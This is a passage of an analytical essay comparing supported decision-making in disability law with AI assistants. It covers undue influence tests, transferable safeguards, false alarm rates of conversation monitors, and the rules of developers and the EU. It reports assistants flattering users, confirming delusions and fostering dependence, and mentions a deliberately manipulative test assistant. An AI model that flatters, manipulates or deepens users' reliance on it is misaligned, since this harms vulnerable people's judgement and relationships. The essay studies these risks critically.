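The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities looks for fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between the supporter and the supported person. Tom was not afraid, and the assistant did not threaten him. If it told him he had an 80 per cent chance of winning Ana back, it had no basis for the number, and a strict reader might call that deception. Some scripts in the study used manipulative tactics, but on the person receiving the message. The Committee would probably find nothing wrong, because its list covers only conduct between Tom and the assistant.

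English courts ask whether someone has overborne the person's will. In *Hall v Hall*, which Craigie quotes, the judge contrasted a will that comes from the person's own wishes with one that is only "the record of someone else's". Tom's message is in someone else's words, but so are most wills, because solicitors write them. Tom asked for the text and could have changed it, so it is hard to say that the assistant overpowered him. The answer might differ for the users who told Claude "I can't think for myself". Lord Donaldson asked whether a patient could still think and decide for himself, but he was thinking of people whom someone else had worn down.

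Craigie's discursive control test comes closest. The test is whether the helper has limited the person's ability to respond to what was already at stake, or to discuss it. A finished script with a sending time directs Tom's attention to tactics and away from whether he is sorry. But Craigie's main examples are threats, incentives and emotional leverage, and the assistant used none of these on Tom. She adds that uninvited advice might also close a discussion down, but Tom asked for advice. If he had raised his feelings, the assistant would presumably have discussed them for as long as he liked.

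All three tests suit a helper who pressures the person, but here most of the influence is invited by the user. Anthropic makes a similar point in its summary, that people gave up their judgement voluntarily and Claude obliged when it could have turned the question back to them. Good support practice deals with this better than the law does. In Bigby and Douglas's framework, supporters find out what the person wants before anyone narrows the options. If the assistant had asked Tom what he wanted Ana to know, it would probably have ended up drafting an apology. The assistant should be redesigned to ask such questions, though failing to ask is a poor reason for a court to cancel a decision.

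### Which safeguards transfer

The table takes the main safeguards from support arrangements and sets out what each would mean for an assistant that anyone can use.

| Safeguard | Equivalent for an assistant | Who could provide it | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen supporter | The user knows she is using AI, can compare assistants and can have a human instead | Developers, independent testers, and employers and services that use assistants | Partly |
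| Limited scope | The user decides which accounts, files and topics the assistant may deal with | Developers, with banks and other services enforcing the limits | Fully for actions, partly for advice |
| No conflict of interest | The provider gains nothing from what the user decides or how long she talks | A public or non-profit provider | Not at all for a commercial assistant |
| Independent advice | Before a serious decision, the user hears from someone unconnected with the assistant | Friends, professionals, free advice services | Partly |
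| Review | The user regularly considers whether the help still suits her, and outsiders check the system | Users, developers, auditors, regulators | Partly |
| Exit | The user can stop at any time and take her records with her | Developers, with regulators enforcing it | Fully in law, partly in practice |
| Remedy | The user gets compensation, and the developer corrects the fault | Courts and regulators | Partly |

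Offering people a choice of assistant is easier than making that choice meaningful. Ruth had known Helen all her life before relying on her, whereas most people find out how an assistant handles a long conversation about a divorce only when they are having one. Published comparisons of assistants would help. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which compared AI with human listeners, suggests that choice also affects results. In the same study, the AI's support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. An employee whose company signs her up for a support chatbot may therefore come to choose it, and her choice will then be weaker evidence that it suits her.

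Limits on scope work well for actions. Tom could let an assistant draft messages but never send them, much as a Texan can tick health but not money on the standard form. This is an ordinary software permission, and the user should be the one to set it. Somebody else had chosen the limit for the man with mild cognitive impairment who couldn't change his own reminder. Limits on topics are weaker, because a conversation can move from a recipe to whether the user should leave her husband.

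English courts often accept that a gift was free of undue influence if the giver had independent legal advice. Asking a second AI assistant is a poor substitute for independent advice, because developers train their models in similar ways and both assistants may flatter the same person. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, Anthropic's rules already require that a qualified person be able to review any recommendation from Claude that affects someone's health or finances. The person affected must also know that AI was involved. These rules bind Anthropic's customers, and they require only that review be possible.

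A monitor could also be built into the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that shows users the manipulative tactics an assistant has used, with a summary of the whole conversation. In the test, two groups talked to the same deliberately manipulative assistant. Like a monitor in British Columbia, the interface gives the person a second view of her helper. It would have done little for Tom, because his assistant wasn't manipulating him.

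Periodic review matters for assistants even though developers tend to test them before release. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that only gives advice gains influence "at the rate its user stops second-guessing it". A test at launch can show that no single answer does much harm, but the user's trust will have changed by the thousandth. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time. After three months, for instance, Tom's assistant might tell him that it had written 40 of his last 50 messages to his mother and ask whether he wanted to continue. This has the same purpose as Colombia's five-year limit on support agreements, but Tom would not have to sign anything.

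A user can stop using an assistant without the two witnesses or the notary that Alaska requires to end a support agreement. But some users in the study told Claude they couldn't get through the day without it, and the right to leave does little for them unless they have another source of support. Compensation is harder to get. Tom would have to show that the message caused the break-up and that the developer was at fault. Even if he succeeded, Ana would still remember what she had read.

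### What happens when software flags conversations

A developer might try to detect harmful conversations automatically. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 90 per cent of harmful conversations and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 8 per cent of its 1,089 flags would be correct.

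The detector wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a hundred, but there are so many harmless conversations that most of its flags are mistakes. At 100 million conversations a day, it would produce more than a million flags. If a person took five minutes to check each one, the developer would need over 11,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would spend most of their time reading harmless private conversations.

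The developer could run the detector only on riskier topics. In Anthropic's chart, about 0.57 per cent of conversations about relationships showed signs of actual distortion. At that rate, about a third of the same detector's flags would be correct, which is a big improvement but still leaves most of them as false alarms.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the assistant asks Tom whether the message sounds like him, a false alarm takes a few seconds of his time. If the system alerts his family or closes his account, being wrong eleven times out of twelve is indefensible. Developers should therefore respond to flags with something the user can ignore, and keep stronger measures for cases that a person has reviewed.

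False alarms would also affect some users more than others. If Ruth asks an assistant to explain every letter and check every text before she sends it, her conversations will look like severe dependence. The false alarm rate could average 1 per cent across all users but be 20 per cent for people like her. The UN Committee objects to tests of mental capacity partly because they are applied to people whose decisions others already watch, and a detector could unintentionally repeat that injustice. Before using one, a developer should measure how often it wrongly flags disabled users and ask them what a flag should do.

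### How an assistant differs from a supporter

Nobody in Tom's conversation can answer for what happened. A judge can ask Helen why she kept sighing about the rent, but an assistant asked about last month's message will only generate a new text about it. The developer can answer in principle, and it has a word-for-word record, which families don't. In disputes over wills, the main witness is dead, but Tom's log would show what he asked for and what he got, provided he could obtain a copy. Human supporters aren't always accountable either, as Kohn's criticism of the American statutes shows. The larger difference is that Helen, unlike the assistant, has to face Ruth every day.

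An assistant also has little information about the user's life. It has only Tom's account of the quarrel, while someone who knew both him and Ana might have said that Ana always sounds angry when she is tired. This matters because other people's thoughts and motives were the most common subject of reality distortion potential in the study. Assistants that remember earlier conversations will have more information, and Sharma and colleagues think this could reduce distortion. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report mostly by researchers at Google, points out that the personalisation that makes assistants helpful also leaves people open to inappropriate influence. Helen, for example, used her knowledge of how to comfort Ruth to keep her in the spare room.

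Developers have commercial interests, and some acknowledge them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave and is used to train it, calls Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success. Helen's conflict of interest is that she cares which flat Ruth takes. The developer gains nothing from that choice unless landlords pay it for referrals, but it does gain if Ruth keeps using the assistant. It therefore has a conflict of interest over how much she should rely on the assistant, and it can't step aside from that question as a relative could step aside from a decision about money.

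Training on approval ratings could turn this interest into behaviour. Developers have long trained assistants on what people prefer, and users preferred conversations with disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 prompts chosen to provoke disempowering answers. They used one of the models that Anthropic trains to predict people's preferences to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the average, so the training signal didn't noticeably worsen or reduce the problem in this test.

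Scale can make an assistant's biases more harmful, but also easier to study and correct. If Helen is too cautious about money, one person misses a holiday, but a similar tendency in a popular assistant could push millions of people in the same direction without any of them noticing a pattern. A developer that finds the tendency can correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do with human supporters. Researchers can also run the same question through an assistant thousands of times, whereas the best American pilot of supported decision-making had nine participants.

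Flattery is the hardest difference to deal with because it looks so much like what Article 12 requires. A supporter should respect the person's will and preferences, and an assistant that agrees with everything she says appears to do this perfectly. When Ruth wanted the expensive flat, Dan respected her by showing her that she would be ten dollars short for her holiday and leaving the choice to her. A flatterer would also have let her decide, but would have called the flat a wonderful idea without mentioning the shortfall.

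The confusion can be dangerous, as it is for the man with psychosis who refuses to eat because he thinks his food is poisoned. A good supporter takes him seriously and looks for sealed food that he trusts. In the severe cases of reality distortion potential, Claude treated everyday coincidences as proof of a plot and used words like "CONFIRMED". Such agreement could be fatal for that man, though he would probably rate it positively.

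Experiments suggest that flattery also affects people who aren't ill. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* quotes a 2026 study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng of Stanford, in which people trusted flattering answers more, became surer that they were right and were less likely to say they would apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the finding in its title partly on experiments that randomly assigned people to a flattering or a neutral assistant. This matters for the safeguard of independent advice, which usually comes from other people. If flattery makes talking to friends feel like more effort, users will be less likely to ask the people who could tell them that the assistant is wrong.

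### The objection that the comparison dilutes disability rights

A disability advocate could reasonably object to comparing supported decision-making with AI assistance. People under guardianship have lost the right to marry, vote or choose where to live, and they fought for Article 12 to get these rights back, whereas Tom has lost a girlfriend. Calling both cases "support" can make a human rights demand look like consumer advice about chatbots. The comparison might also lead governments to treat an app as the support they owe, and companies to use the language of safeguards to justify watching disabled users more closely than everyone else.

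Part of the answer is that many of the safeguards discussed here were never specific to disability law. The rules on undue influence come from disputes over wills, gifts and loans. Craigie reports that the Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland recommends looking to areas of law unrelated to disability because that avoids discrimination. Applying the same standard to Tom and Ruth supports the advocates' claim that everybody relies on others and that disabled people shouldn't face special suspicion for it.

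That answer covers the safeguards but not the right to legal capacity. If Tom's assistant fails him, he keeps his legal capacity, whereas a disabled person whose support fails may end up with a guardian. The term "supported decision-making" is better kept for arrangements in which someone's legal power to decide is at stake. Tom just had bad help. Craigie ends by asking whether the supporter or the state is the greater threat to a disabled person's freedom. Most users of assistants don't face that threat from the state, so safeguards that merely annoy Tom could do Ruth considerable harm. For that reason alone, disabled people should have a say in designing them.

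The worry about governments is harder to dismiss, because the comparison doesn't rule out a ministry replacing Dan with an AI subscription. The best protection is to insist that Article 12 obliges the state to provide support the person has chosen, and that an assistant she didn't choose fails the first test in the table.

### What developers and the EU require

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for their assistants' behavior that address reliance. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic warns against obsequiousness and distinguishes helpfulness from pleasing the user. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, Claude can simply write code for a user who wants working code, but should take a different approach if she has said she wants to learn to program. Claude should give emotional support to someone who seeks it, while showing some concern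 for whether she has other people to turn to.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, is more specific about emotional ties. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to support people's connections to the wider world, to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself, and not to flatter. OpenAI's rule is easier to check, since a reviewer can look for language that discourages someone from seeing her friends. Anthropic's rule covers more kinds of reliance, but it requires the assistant to judge what the user would endorse from the conversation alone. Like Szmukler's distinction between a person's lasting will and her wishes of the moment, it risks letting someone else decide what she really wants. Anthropic partly guards against this by asking Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

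Neither document gives the user a right. If Claude encourages Tom to depend on it, he can complain to Anthropic, which wrote the rule, trained the model and would judge the complaint. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour won't always match the constitution. In this respect the documents are closer to a supporter's promise to do her best than to the fiduciary duty Texas imposes on supporters.

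The European Union's AI Act is binding but covers much less. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator need not prove that the company intended the distortion, because the ban also covers systems that only have that effect.

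The ban probably doesn't cover Tom, because he has no vulnerability of the listed kind and a break-up may not count as significant harm. It could cover Ruth. If a shopping assistant learned that she says "yes" to make people stop talking and kept offering her loans until she accepted one she couldn't repay, that would seem to be exploitation in the Act's sense. The man who thinks his food is poisoned is a harder case. The harm could be extremely serious, but an assistant that agrees with everyone isn't obviously exploiting his psychosis. A regulator would have to argue that the company was profiting from people like him by knowingly leaving the flattery in place because users liked it.

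Like presumed undue influence in English law, the ban depends heavily on a bad outcome, so it wouldn't cover an assistant that steered Ruth into staying with Helen and saving her money. It names disability as a source of vulnerability, which Craigie and others distrust, but it restricts the company and leaves the disabled person free to decide. A developer could still undo that advantage and restrict Ruth if it tried to comply by refusing to discuss loans with anyone who mentions a disability.
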